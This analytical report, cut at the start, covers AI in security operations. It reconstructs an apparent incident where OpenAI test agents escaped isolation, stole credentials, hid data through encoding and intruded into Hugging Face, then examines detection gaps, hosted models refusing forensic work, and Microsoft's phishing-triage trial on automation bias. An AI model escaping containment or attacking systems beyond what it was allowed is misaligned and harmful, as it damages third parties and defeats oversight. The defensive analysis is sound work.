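| 18–19 July | OpenAI staff see signs that the agents escaped |
| Tuesday 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face therefore had about two and a half days to catch the agents, rather than the campaign's full four and a half. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) places those two and a half days before the 17,600 actions, but that total covers everything the agents did from Thursday to Monday. Saturday was the busiest day, with 7,677 actions, or about five a minute.

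Neither the disclosure nor noze gives the time of the first alert, although noze times several of the intruder's steps to the minute. The clearest sign that a person had acted is that the security team cut network access on Monday, after a weekend in which the agents had moved through several clusters. The disclosure, published on a Thursday, dates the detection and response to "earlier this week", which also suggests Monday.

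### What the language model contributed

According to the disclosure, Hugging Face uses a language model to triage its security monitoring output and separate real signals from daily noise. Correlating those signals flagged the compromise.

Each linked signal multiplies the odds of an attack, as each detector in a sequence does. As an invented example, suppose one machine in 100,000 has an intruder, and a new credential, an unfamiliar website and a program with unusual privileges are each 20 times as common on such a machine. One of these signals raises the chance of an intruder to only about 1 in 5,000, while all three raise it to about 7% if they are independent. But a software update could cause all three at once, in which case they would be little better evidence than one.

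The individual signals seem to have been weak. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, describes the agents' reconnaissance as low-confidence probes that each fell below the threshold for escalation. Vectra AI, which sells detection products, argues that the intruder was caught by correlating the anomalies, not by the anomalies alone.

Hugging Face does not explain whether the language model or ordinary software linked the signals. If ordinary software did, the model's part was to filter them, which is useful but is only part of detecting an intrusion. People may also have done some of the linking. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes a passage of the timeline in which the company describes having to "correlate thousands of low-signal events across several systems" while the agent kept trying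 new paths.

The disclosure omits figures that another SOC would need to decide whether to copy the system: the false alarm rate, the number of alerts a day, and how many signals about this intrusion the model classified as noise. In simulations, similar triage often closed alerts about real attacks. One detected intrusion cannot establish recall either, because nobody knows how many others the system missed.

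This intruder was also unusually noisy. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* points out that most of the 17,600 actions failed, and each failure was another chance to set off a detector. A careful person with one stolen password might produce only a few signals. But noise can also help an attacker. By Hatagale's count, only 56 actions, about 0.3% of the total, took data out, and analysts had to find them among thousands of failed ones.

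Other teams can test their own detectors on the same attack using Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay of 17,613 actions in nine phases. Hatagale suggests running the recorded campaign against a monitored system, noting the action at which each detector first fires, and checking whether that detector also fires on ordinary work. This would measure both detection and false alarms, but it would take some effort because the replay shows representative commands and hides some details.

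### Why nobody came sooner

The alarm at Hugging Face apparently did not reach anyone with enough urgency, whereas at 3CX people saw correct alarms and dismissed them. Hatagale writes that Hugging Face's software linked the signals but failed to raise the alert's severity and page the on-call team, which delayed the response. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, similarly reports that the system did not rate the finding as critical enough to wake the team in time.

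noze agrees about the severity but reports that correlation was missing, so the signals never formed a single picture while the attack was running. This is hard to reconcile with the disclosure, which credits correlation with revealing the compromise. Both could be true if the software linked the signals only near the end. The simpler explanation is that it linked them earlier and rated the result too low. All three accounts draw on the same timeline, so their agreement about severity is one piece of evidence, not three.

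Hugging Face's own list of fixes makes the secondary reports much more believable, though it does not prove that a particular alert waited unread for hours. The company says it improved its detection and alerting so that a high-severity signal "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week". It would have had little reason to announce this if its alerts had already done so, and the agents gained most of their access over a weekend.

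Paging someone only for severe alerts would not have helped if the software had rated this one as moderate, so Hugging Face also has to get the rating right. The missing false alarm rate matters here too, because someone paged for ten harmless alerts each weekend would soon stop hurrying.

It is unclear how much harm the delay caused. The agents gained administrator control at 22:43 on Saturday, and their last recorded action came 39 and a half hours later. A responder who started work on Saturday afternoon might have stopped them from gaining that control. Without the time of the first alert, outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from the missing page.

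Lee recommends planting fake credentials and servers, because agents find them hard to tell from real ones. Employees have no reason to use them, so an alarm from one is rarely false and can justify waking someone. Recorded Future proposes letting software act alone where delay is harmful and a mistake is easy to reverse. Disconnecting one machine that processes datasets might qualify, but shutting down a whole cluster probably would not. Recorded Future sells such automation, though it also warns that indiscriminate blocking can itself cause an outage.

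The response looks competent from the point when people became involved. Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and told the public within three days of the last recorded action. OpenAI's account supports part of this. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and learned that it already had. OpenAI also discovered through this exchange that its agents were responsible.

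The limited damage is weaker evidence of a good response, because a Hugging Face employee told Forlini that the agents had issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. An intruder who wanted to delete data or demand a ransom might have done far more harm over the same weekend. Vectra AI concludes that "detection worked". An opinion article in CyberScoop agrees but adds that detection came too late to stop the agents from reading private data and stealing keys, which fits the evidence better.

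### Investigating with a model that would not refuse

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack largely from the attacking agents' logs. While stopping the intrusion, its team retrieved some of these logs from the outside machine and matched them with the company's records. The team then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 events, build a timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real effects from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

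Nobody ran a timed comparison, but a large time saving is plausible. At one minute per action, reading all 17,600 actions would take an analyst about 293 hours, or 37 eight-hour shifts. Hugging Face also grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, and reading those at one minute each would still take 13 shifts.

Hugging Face first tried hosted models, which run on the provider's computers under the provider's safety rules. Forlini identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Their safeguards blocked much of the work because it involved real attack commands and malicious code, and could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, so Hugging Face was able to analyze the attack data and the stolen credentials without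 sending them outside the company.

noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, because the agents had encoded their data. After switching to GLM-5.2, the team used it to work out the encoding and find the rest. A company needs to know which credentials were stolen to revoke them individually, but it can also replace all of its credentials as a precaution. Hugging Face began a broader replacement as well.

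The hosted models' refusals may have been reasonable. An explanation of how malicious code works helps both defenders and people who want to reuse the code, and a request seldom proves who sent it. Hugging Face says the episode is no argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose and test a model before an incident that they can run themselves, and Lee agrees that a process for requesting exceptions is no substitute. Providers could approve security teams in advance, but a team may not have time to apply during an attack.

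Running a large model was also easier for Hugging Face than it would be for most companies, because hosting models is its business. A model that does not refuse the work can still get it wrong, so the test beforehand should measure accuracy as well as how often the model refuses.

### How far others have checked the reconstruction

Some of the results are easy to verify. Decoding with the wrong key normally produces gibberish, so readable text is good evidence that the team found the right key. The company can also check a recovered credential against the system that issued it. It has no comparable test for what the agents intended or which traces were decoys.

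Lee describes confusing evidence that mixed events with the agents' monologues and with benchmark code that looked like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. The responders could not tell this code from real rootkits, so they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. This was sensible because it removed the suspicious code whether or not it was dangerous.

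Some early conclusions were wrong or incomplete. On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the attack, and suggested it was either a hosted model tricked into ignoring its rules or an unrestricted open-weight one. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had been running on its own test models. The agents had also used Modal Labs' platform as a base. On 29 July, Hugging Face updated its account to clarify that they had got in through a Modal customer's unsecured service and had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure.

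OpenAI contributed to the timeline, but it was one of the two companies involved. More independent evidence comes from a threat intelligence company's report, published by SC Media as *Dead drops in public*. The company found two public repositories where the agents had stored working files, and retrieved 510 of the 544 items it catalogued. It collected the files itself, so it did not have to rely on Hugging Face's logs. But the files were uploaded in less than nine hours, from Saturday evening to early Sunday, during a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

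Redwood Research and METR (2026), two organisations that study AI risks, investigated on OpenAI's premises instead. They examined transcripts from roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free model access, and OpenAI chose the dates they could examine. Transcripts are better evidence than server logs of what the agents were trying to do, but they contain much less about when Hugging Face's alarms fired or why nobody responded sooner.

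Hundreds of security executives reviewed the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). Lee, who co-wrote it, says the people who handled the incident also reviewed it. They could correct factual errors, but their approval doesn't independently confirm the account. Hugging Face had brought in outside forensic specialists by 16 July, but noze still listed independent forensic confirmation as an open question after the timeline came out.

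The evidence that the agents took little data also has limits. noze reports that network logs rule out bulk extraction, but Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that finding no bulk extraction in the logs someone reviewed does not mean that nothing left. The evidence that the agents did not alter Hugging Face's published software is stronger. The company checked its packages against their expected digests, values computed from a file's contents that change if the file is altered, and they matched. If the agents could not also have changed the stored digests, this result holds even if a language model misunderstood the attack.

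## How analysts treated wrong verdicts in Microsoft's phishing trial

A SOC that uses software to classify alerts usually relies on analysts to catch the software's mistakes. A trial published by a Microsoft employee in October 2025 tested this by planting wrong verdicts. Compared with analysts who saw no verdict, those who saw a wrong one did about as well when the software labeled a harmless email malicious, but missed the attack almost three times as often when it labeled a malicious email harmless.

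Automation bias means following an automated verdict when other available evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. SOC practitioners who took part in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked such over-reliance as a greater concern than hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up.

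### Planting mistakes in a queue of 25 emails

Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent uses a language model to classify emails that employees have reported as suspicious. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent closes a report if it classifies the email as harmless and leaves the report open for an analyst if it classifies the email as malicious.

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, randomly assigned 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft to three groups:

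| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | What they saw of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Nothing |
| Aware | 56 | Those the agent called malicious came first | Its verdicts, short explanations and stated accuracy |
| Blind | 59 | Same as the aware group | Nothing |

Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. For each email, they could open a folder with screenshots, links, the email's text and safe copies of attachments. They then had to choose "malicious" or "not malicious" and could not go back. A correct answer earned four points for a malicious email and one for a harmless email. Analysts who completed the task in good faith received between $35 and $85, depending on their speed and score.

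The emails came from a pool of 93, 11 of which expert graders had judged malicious. The agent judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to invent its mistakes. To make a false "benign" verdict, he took a malicious email, reversed the verdict and attached an explanation suited to a harmless email. For example, he paired an attack that impersonated Microsoft 365 with the explanation for a harmless Microsoft 365 email. He made ten false "benign" verdicts and five false "malicious" ones.

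Every queue had one mistake of each kind, along with four malicious and 19 harmless emails that the agent had judged correctly. The agent therefore appeared to find four of the five malicious emails. Four of its five "malicious" verdicts (80%) and 19 of its 20 "not malicious" verdicts (95%) were correct, which is roughly what Bono told the aware group.

### How large the gains were

Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. He calculated this figure by assuming that analysts read only the emails the agent calls malicious, although in the trial they read all 25. He attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter, sorted queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. If 12% of emails are malicious and the agent picks out exactly those, an analyst would read only about one email in eight.

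The gain depends on how often the agent is wrong and how common attacks are:

| | Agent makes no mistakes | Agent has 80% precision and recall |
|---|---|---|
| 12% of emails malicious | 6.5 times | 5.0 times |
| 20% of emails malicious | 4.0 times | 3.1 times |

Five times is a better estimate than 6.5, which assumes a perfect agent. Bono says that a detection rate of 80% is close to Microsoft's own measurements on large samples, and an agent with that rate would find all 11 malicious emails in a small pool about 9% of the time. The trial's other headline figure, a 77% improvement in accuracy (F1 score), also assumes a perfect agent. With the 80% agent, the improvement is 48%.

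With the 80% agent, analysts who read only the flagged emails would find 70% of the malicious ones, against 79% in the control group. After adjusting for experience, Bono puts the difference at four percentage points, which is not statistically significant, and concludes that the gains did not reduce protection. But his p-value implies a range from about 15 points worse to eight points better, so the trial is too small to rule out a substantial loss.

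Microsoft's marketing claims more than the trial found. Pinkston (2025), in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, announced that the agent was generally available and had "Identified 6.5X more malicious alerts", leaving out "per minute". Microsoft repeated the claim around the RSA Conference in 2026, comparing the agent with "human analysts working alone". Analysts working alone found 79% of the malicious emails, so even a perfect detector could find only about 1.3 times as many.

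Product comparisons can also leave out results for cases where the product is wrong, which Bono's trial includes. The summary of Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that analysts using Dropzone AI's product were 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurate, but gives no figures for wrong verdicts.

### What analysts did with a false "benign" verdict

The table gives the share of wrong answers for each kind of email. The control group judged the same kinds of email without seeing the verdicts.

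| Agent's verdict | Control group wrong | Aware group wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "malicious" | 18% | 12% |
| False "malicious" | 48% | 54% |
| Correct "not malicious" | 35% | 14% |
| False "not malicious" | 17% | 46% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. Each analyst saw one false "not malicious" verdict, so 46% is about 26 of 56 people and 17% is about nine of 52. By a standard calculation, the true difference is probably between 13 and 46 percentage points.

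Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts. The trial supports this less firmly, because the same calculation for false "malicious" verdicts gives a range from 13 points fewer mistakes to 24 points more. Bono also points out that the aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails, about 2.8 minutes each against 1.9. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but only minutes match its totals for the whole queue.) However, the aware group received most of its malicious emails at the start, when the task was new, which could account for some of the extra time.

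The order of the emails could also have contributed to the missed attacks. In the aware group, the email with the false "not malicious" verdict always came after the first five, among 19 harmless ones. The blind group saw the same order without verdicts, so its results could show how much the order mattered, but Bono's breakdown of these mistakes compares only the aware and control groups.

Seeing the verdicts seems to have made analysts less willing to call an email malicious, rather than worse at judging emails. Among the emails that the agent had cleared, they raised fewer false alarms and missed more attacks, much as a detector does when its threshold is raised. The measure d′ estimates how well people can tell two kinds of item apart, regardless of which answer they favour. Calculated from the table, d′ was about 1.2 in the aware group and 1.3 in the control group.

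Analysts may have deferred more to "not malicious" verdicts because those verdicts are harder to check. In Bono's examples, the explanation for a malicious email describes a fake DocuSign notice with a link to an unrelated site, so an analyst can look at the link. The explanation for a harmless email says that the agent found no evidence of phishing, so an analyst has to recheck the whole email. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research in which people relied less on AI when checking its advice took less effort than doing the task themselves. The same effect would fit Bono's results, but his trial did not test for it.

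### Why agreeing was partly rational

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By that definition, the 26 analysts who missed the attack over-relied on the agent. But they did not know which verdict was wrong, and the information they had gave them more reason to agree than to disagree.

Suppose an analyst has not yet opened an email that the agent calls harmless. Given the stated accuracy, it has a 5% chance of being malicious. Answering "malicious" would earn 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 points on average, while answering "not malicious" would earn 0.95. If *p* is the chance that the email is malicious, answering "malicious" scores higher only when

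4*p* > 1 − *p*

which means that *p* has to exceed 20%.

Reading the email provides more evidence, but often not enough to justify overruling the agent. Without the agent, analysts called 83% of these malicious emails malicious, but also 35% of the harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, a judgment with that accuracy raises the chance that the email is malicious from 5% to only about 11%, so an analyst who found the email somewhat suspicious would still score better by agreeing with the agent. Overruling it made sense only when the evidence was unusually clear.

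The scores confirm this. On the 20 emails the agent cleared, the aware group averaged about 18.5 points and the control group about 15.7. Copying the agent's verdicts would have earned 19 points and taken less time.

A SOC may not want its analysts to make the same trade-off. The trial valued a detected attack at four times a correctly dismissed email. If a missed attack does more than about eight times as much harm as a false alarm, an analyst who sees an 11% chance that an email is an attack should overrule the agent. Deferring to the agent was therefore partly a sensible response to the trial's scoring, which may undervalue catching attacks.

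### Whether anyone should read what the agent clears

Bono recommends that analysts not review "not malicious" verdicts, because they usually agree with the agent and their time is better spent elsewhere. The trial's figures allow an estimate of the downside of skipping these reviews.

Take 833 reported emails, of which 100 are malicious, and an agent with 80% precision and recall. It flags 80 of the malicious emails and 20 harmless ones, then clears the other 733. The table applies the error rates and reading times from the trial:

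| What analysts read | Malicious emails found | Harmless emails called malicious | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 100 flagged emails | 70 | 11 | 4.3 hours |
| All of them, with the verdicts visible | 81 | 111 | 26.7 hours |
| All of them, judging the cleared ones as well as the control group did | 87 | 260 | 33.5 hours |
| All of them, without an agent | About 80 | 260 | 32.5 hours |

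When analysts can see the verdict, reading the cleared emails takes about 22 hours and adds about 11 detections, or roughly one every two hours. Among the flagged emails, they find one every four minutes. Bono is right that the cleared emails yield far fewer detections per hour, so a team short of time should read the flagged emails first.

His claim that the benefit is minimal is harder to accept, because 11 more detections is an increase of about 15%. If analysts judged the cleared emails as accurately as the control group did, they would find about 17 more, an increase of 24%. Whether the extra detections are worth another 22 to 29 hours depends on how much damage a successful phishing email can do and what else the analysts would be doing.

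Analysts' tendency to agree with the agent is also a weak reason to stop reviewing its verdicts. The more they defer, the fewer mistakes they find, even if the agent makes many. Analysts miss six of the 17 possible detections because they can see the verdict, so the result may instead be a reason to hide the verdict from them.

These estimates probably overstate what a review would find. Bono made the false "not malicious" verdicts from emails that the agent had recognised as attacks, and emails that actually fool the agent are likely to be harder for people too. On the other hand, he ensured that the false explanations did not obviously conflict with the emails, whereas a real mistaken explanation might, which would help an analyst notice the error. A better agent would also leave fewer missed attacks for a review to find. With 95% recall, it would miss five attacks in 100, and reviewing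 its verdicts would recover about three or four.

If nobody reads any cleared emails, the SOC will also struggle to notice when drift makes the agent miss more attacks. The trial measured only one version of the agent at one time, before its general release.

Microsoft sells the agent, and the recommendation matches how the product already works. This does not make the trial wrong, and Bono published the result about missed attacks that casts doubt on his argument. But independent researchers should repeat the trial, especially since Microsoft has extended the same agent, in preview, to alerts about stolen accounts and intrusions in cloud systems. The trial tested only phishing emails, and wrongly closing an alert about a compromised account could do far more harm.

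### Analysts and an assistant in a university SOC

The trial's participants spent less than an hour, on average, judging emails from somebody else's company. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied analysts handling their own organisation's alerts. Over 14 months, two doctoral students worked as junior analysts in a large university's SOC and built an assistant called the Companion. It looks up the addresses and devices in an alert and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation, but an analyst has to close the alert.

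During the last four months, the researchers offered the Companion to other experienced analysts, who could choose when to use it. They examined 108 alerts handled by six people, though three of the six handled 100 of them. The analysts reused at least part of the Companion's text in 91% of their final reports, but reached the same verdict in only 67%. Combining the study's counts gives this breakdown:

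| Companion's verdict | Closed as benign | Left uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Of the analysts' 36 changes, 34 made an alert less serious, and the analysts accepted all 38 "benign" verdicts. Banstola and colleagues are reassured that the analysts did not simply accept what the Companion wrote. That is fair for its "malicious" and "uncertain" verdicts, but nobody independently checked the 38 "benign" ones, so, as at Sophos, the analysts' agreement does not show that those verdicts were right.

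In the seven outright disagreements, the Companion labeled the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. The researchers found that the Companion was clearly wrong in one of them. A computer had contacted a harmless service that reports a visitor's internet address. Some password-stealing malware also uses this service, and the alert linked to an example of such malware as background. The Companion wrote as if that malware were on the computer.

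Banstola and colleagues describe the other six as judgement calls. Five depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when the traffic matched a signature for malicious activity. In four of those, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, which came from well-known cloud providers. Closing those alerts was reasonable if the question was whether anyone had to act, but blocked traffic can still come from an attacker.

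The analysts often had context that the Companion lacked. Of the 26 uncertain alerts they closed as benign, 15 concerned Cloudflare tunnels, which make a private computer reachable from the internet. Students at the university run their own devices and routinely set up such tunnels, but an intruder can use the same service.

### Evidence that is quick to check

At first, the Companion reported its search results as text. The results were correct, but analysts did not want to rely on them, and one repeated every search by hand. The researchers then added a screenshot of each page the Companion consulted. A separate program captured the screenshots, so the language model could not make them up, and analysts already attached screenshots to their own reports.

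Analysts used the Companion on 1.4% of the SOC's alerts in the first four weeks and 47.9% in the last four. The screenshots probably account for some of this increase, but the researchers also rewrote the Companion's instructions and the analysts grew more familiar with it. Only three of the 108 alerts came before the screenshots, too few to usefully compare how much text the analysts reused before and after.

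A screenshot is good evidence that a search returned a particular result, but much weaker evidence that the verdict is right. The clean VirusTotal result at 3CX was also genuine, but the conclusion drawn from it was wrong. Screenshots may therefore encourage analysts to trust a wrong verdict if they check only that the evidence is real.

Text without a screenshot can contain invented details. In one draft, the Companion named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered the mistake by asking where the address had come from. The researchers found no other invention of this kind.

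One analyst later told Banstola and colleagues, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The researchers think analysts were probably cautious partly because they were using an unofficial tool at their own risk, and say trust could change if a SOC formally adopted it.

### Whether experts are less easily misled

Some research suggests that people defer less to automation when they are experts doing their normal work. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Of the nine, five used online workers with no stake in the task, two used experts on tasks unlike their own, and three gave experts a realistic task and found much weaker evidence of bias. These groups add up to ten, so the count is approximate. All four studies that found no automation bias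 also gave experts a realistic task.

The participants in Microsoft's trial were professional analysts paid to do a familiar kind of task, but the emails came from another company, the agent was new to them, and mistakes had no real consequences. In their own SOC, they might defer to the agent less, or they might defer more because months of correct verdicts would give them more reason to trust the next one.

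Other experiments found that wrong AI suggestions strongly affected even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, tutors who saw only the AI's label were wrong in 66% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 75.5% for online workers.

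Recent practice at a task may matter more than general experience. In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year of experience found 8–9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than more experienced analysts did. Bono suggests this is because junior analysts spend more of their working day on reported phishing. His figure covers all malicious emails, so it is unclear whether junior analysts were also better at spotting the agent's mistakes.

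## Training analysts to question automated verdicts

Professional analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial missed far more attacks when the software had wrongly cleared them. There is little direct evidence that training makes security analysts better at overruling a wrong verdict. There is somewhat better evidence for changing how analysts work, such as having them judge a case before they see the software's verdict, though most of it comes from outside security.

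### What six Navy analysts misunderstood

In *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020) watched six analysts from US Navy SOCs use two machine learning tools on the National Cyber Range, a large test network with no connection to the outside world. The simulated organisation had about 1,000 network addresses, and software imitated its users. The researchers attacked it once for each tool, infecting one machine, scanning others, stealing an administrator's credentials, moving to a second machine and copying data out. Each session lasted 75 minutes, and the analysts explained aloud what they were doing.

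One tool, a commercial product that the researchers could not name, pulled files out of network traffic and scored them from 1 (harmless) to 10 (malicious). The other, a government tool called Situ, scored network traffic by how unusual it was.

The analysts had little trouble using the file scores, but the product also displayed a confidence level that was always 100%. One analyst asked, "Why trust this score?" The suspicion was reasonable, because a confidence level that never changes cannot help analysts decide which verdicts to doubt.

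Situ caused more confusion because a high score meant that traffic was unusual, not that it was malicious, and some analysts did not distinguish between the two. Analysts also used the scores in different ways. One looked only at traffic above a personal cut-off and dismissed anything that carried little data, although an attacker's commands to an infected machine can be very short. Another relied mainly on which addresses were connected. A third understood that the unusual events should form a sequence, but did not know how to choose which ones to examine more closely.

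The researchers counted a false conclusion whenever an analyst mistook harmless activity for an attack. With Situ, the six analysts reached 20 false conclusions and 15 true ones, so 57% were false. The average rate with the file scanner was 28%, but the scanner's task was easier, and an analyst could avoid all false conclusions by just repeating its flags. Neither rate includes the attack steps that analysts missed.

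Oesch and colleagues had explained to the analysts how Situ calculated its scores and had let them ask questions. Afterwards, only one of the six claimed to understand the scores. That analyst identified the most attack steps with Situ and had the lowest rate of false conclusions, at 43%. The analyst with the personal cut-off had the highest, at 80%. This fits the idea that understanding a score helps people use it, but six people are too few to establish that, or to support the study's more surprising finding that neither education nor years of experience was related to performance.

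Despite the confusion, the analysts were overwhelmingly positive about using both tools at work. A SOC therefore cannot assume that analysts who like a tool understand it.

### What practitioners want from an explanation

Both tools gave the Navy analysts less information about their scores than they wanted. For Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, in *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, the question was what kind of information would help. They interviewed 18 security practitioners, recruited in 2021 and 2022, and showed them four ways of explaining a model's verdict:

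| Explanation | Example | Thought it would help, of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | The file contacted a known attack server | 15 |
| Confidence | The file is malicious with 90% confidence | 14 |
| Similar examples | The file resembles three known pieces of malware | 16 |
| Highlighted history | The same file appeared in earlier attacks | 16 |

Ten participants wanted explanations to help them judge whether the model was right, and nine wanted help understanding the event itself. Nobody thought a confidence figure would help with the second, since it doesn't describe what the attacker did. One manager compared a machine-learning alert to a "check engine light" because somebody still has to find out what is wrong. The manager wanted to know which addresses to block and how to stop the attacker reaching other machines, but also considered specific advice riskier than a general explanation,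 since bad advice can make an incident worse.

The participants disagreed about confidence figures. A manager would have sent any verdict with a confidence below 70% to a person, while a researcher objected that in security "you don't want to be 72% confident". Hiding the figure would not make the verdict more certain. The 70% rule would let through mistakes to which the model assigned high confidence.

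One engineer worried that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack. Another suggested showing analysts how 50 experienced colleagues had prioritised similar alerts. That would pass on useful local knowledge, but also any mistakes those colleagues shared.

Only two of the 18 interviewees were security analysts, and seven were managers, so the interviews show more about what people who choose and build tools want than about what helps during a shift. They also took place before language-model agents could write a fluent explanation for every alert. Analysts now get more explanations than the Navy group did, so they have more need to know how to test them.

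### Five questions to put to a verdict

The failures at 3CX, Cylance and elsewhere suggest what an analyst needs to know before accepting or overruling a verdict:

1. What data did the model see, and what did it not see? This applies both to its training data and to the evidence for the alert at hand.
2. What does its score mean? It could be a probability, a measure of how unusual something is, or only a position in a ranking.
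3. How often is this verdict right at this site, for this kind of alert? For a "malicious" verdict, the answer is the precision. For a "benign" verdict, it is the share of cleared alerts that really were harmless. That share can exceed 99% even if the model misses half the attacks, because attacks are rare.
4. When did someone last test the model, and against what? A test against analysts' past decisions measures agreement with analysts, and an old test may predate changes in the traffic.
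5. Who could have influenced the input? An intruder can often choose a file's name or write a plausible comment, but may be unable to edit a record held on another system.

Analysts may need prompting to ask the last question, since only four of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed named resistance to attack as an important factor in choosing a tool. The questions also apply to rules that people write. One manager described staff who could not interpret a signature's alert and had to find the person who wrote the signature.

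Asking all five questions about every alert would take too long. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, cites a 2025 survey by the training organisation SANS that found two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep pace with their alerts. But a SOC can answer the first four questions once for each model and kind of alert, and keep the answers on a single page. Analysts then only have to answer the fifth for each alert and do any check that follows from it.

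### One alert, worked through

At 02:10 on a Sunday, a detector at a hypothetical company raises an alert because a finance department laptop has uploaded 3 GB to a cloud storage service. A triage agent gives the alert a risk score of 0.12 and recommends closing it. Its reasons are that the upload came from the company's usual file-syncing program and that the folder is named "quarter-end archive".

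The agent saw the network traffic and the two names. It did not see which account at the storage service received the files.

The score comes straight from a model, and nobody has compared such scores with outcomes, so the analyst should not read 0.12 as a 12% chance of theft. The SOC's own records provide a better starting estimate. Analysts once reviewed 400 upload alerts that the agent had called harmless, without seeing its verdicts, and found four thefts, or 1 in 100. This estimate is rough because the review took place five months ago, before the company changed its syncing program.

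An intruder using the laptop could have chosen both names, so the agent's whole explanation rests on details an intruder could fake. The storage service's good reputation proves little, because anyone can open an account there. The web proxy, a server that all the company's web traffic passes through, records the receiving account. Nobody using the laptop can edit that record, and checking it takes two minutes.

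Suppose 90% of thefts and 5% of harmless uploads go to an account outside the company. If the proxy shows an outside account, the odds of theft rise 18-fold, from 1:99 to 18:99, which is a chance of about 15%. If it shows the company's own account, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

The analyst now needs to know how high a chance justifies escalation. The company considers a missed theft 50 times as costly as a needless escalation. If *p* is the chance of theft, escalating is worthwhile when

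50*p* > 1 − *p*

which means that *p* has to exceed 1/51, or about 2%. At the starting estimate of 1%, closing the alert would have been defensible. The proxy shows an outside account, so the analyst escalates. The age of the review doesn't matter much here, since the decision would change only if the starting chance were really below about 1 in 900.

The analyst writes on the ticket: "I escalated this alert because the files went to an account outside the company. The agent did not have the proxy record, and its reasons depend on names that anyone using the laptop could choose." A colleague can check each of these statements, but could not check a ticket that only said the upload looked suspicious. If the proxy had shown the files going to the company's own account, the same reasoning would have justified closing the alert.

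### Training methods and their evidence

Trainers can teach this arithmetic without Bayes' rule by using counts. Of 10,000 such uploads, 100 are thefts. Of these, 90 go to outside accounts, as do 495 of the 9,900 harmless uploads. An upload to an outside account is a theft in 90 of 585 cases, or about 15%. Psychologists have tested this format mainly on students and doctors, who tend to solve such problems more often with counts than with percentages. These results don't show that counts also help people resist a wrong verdict. Teaching base rates could even make analysts defer more, because the rarity of attacks is a good reason to believe a verdict that an alert is harmless.

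A more direct way to address deference is to ask people to decide before they see the software's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) warns that delaying a recommendation can also make people rely on it too little, particularly experienced analysts who already distrust AI. That research concerns AI-assisted decisions in general, not alert triage. A SOC would lose much of the time automation saves if analysts had to judge every alert first, so the method suits a sample of alerts or the most serious ones.

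A SOC can also plant errors by attaching false "benign" verdicts to past attacks, mixing those attacks into a practice queue, and showing analysts their mistakes immediately. Microsoft's trial planted errors in front of professional analysts, but to measure their mistakes rather than to train them. Other fields offer some indirect support. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of military cadets, quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Occasional mistakes may keep people checking, and a very accurate tool makes too few of them to have that effect.

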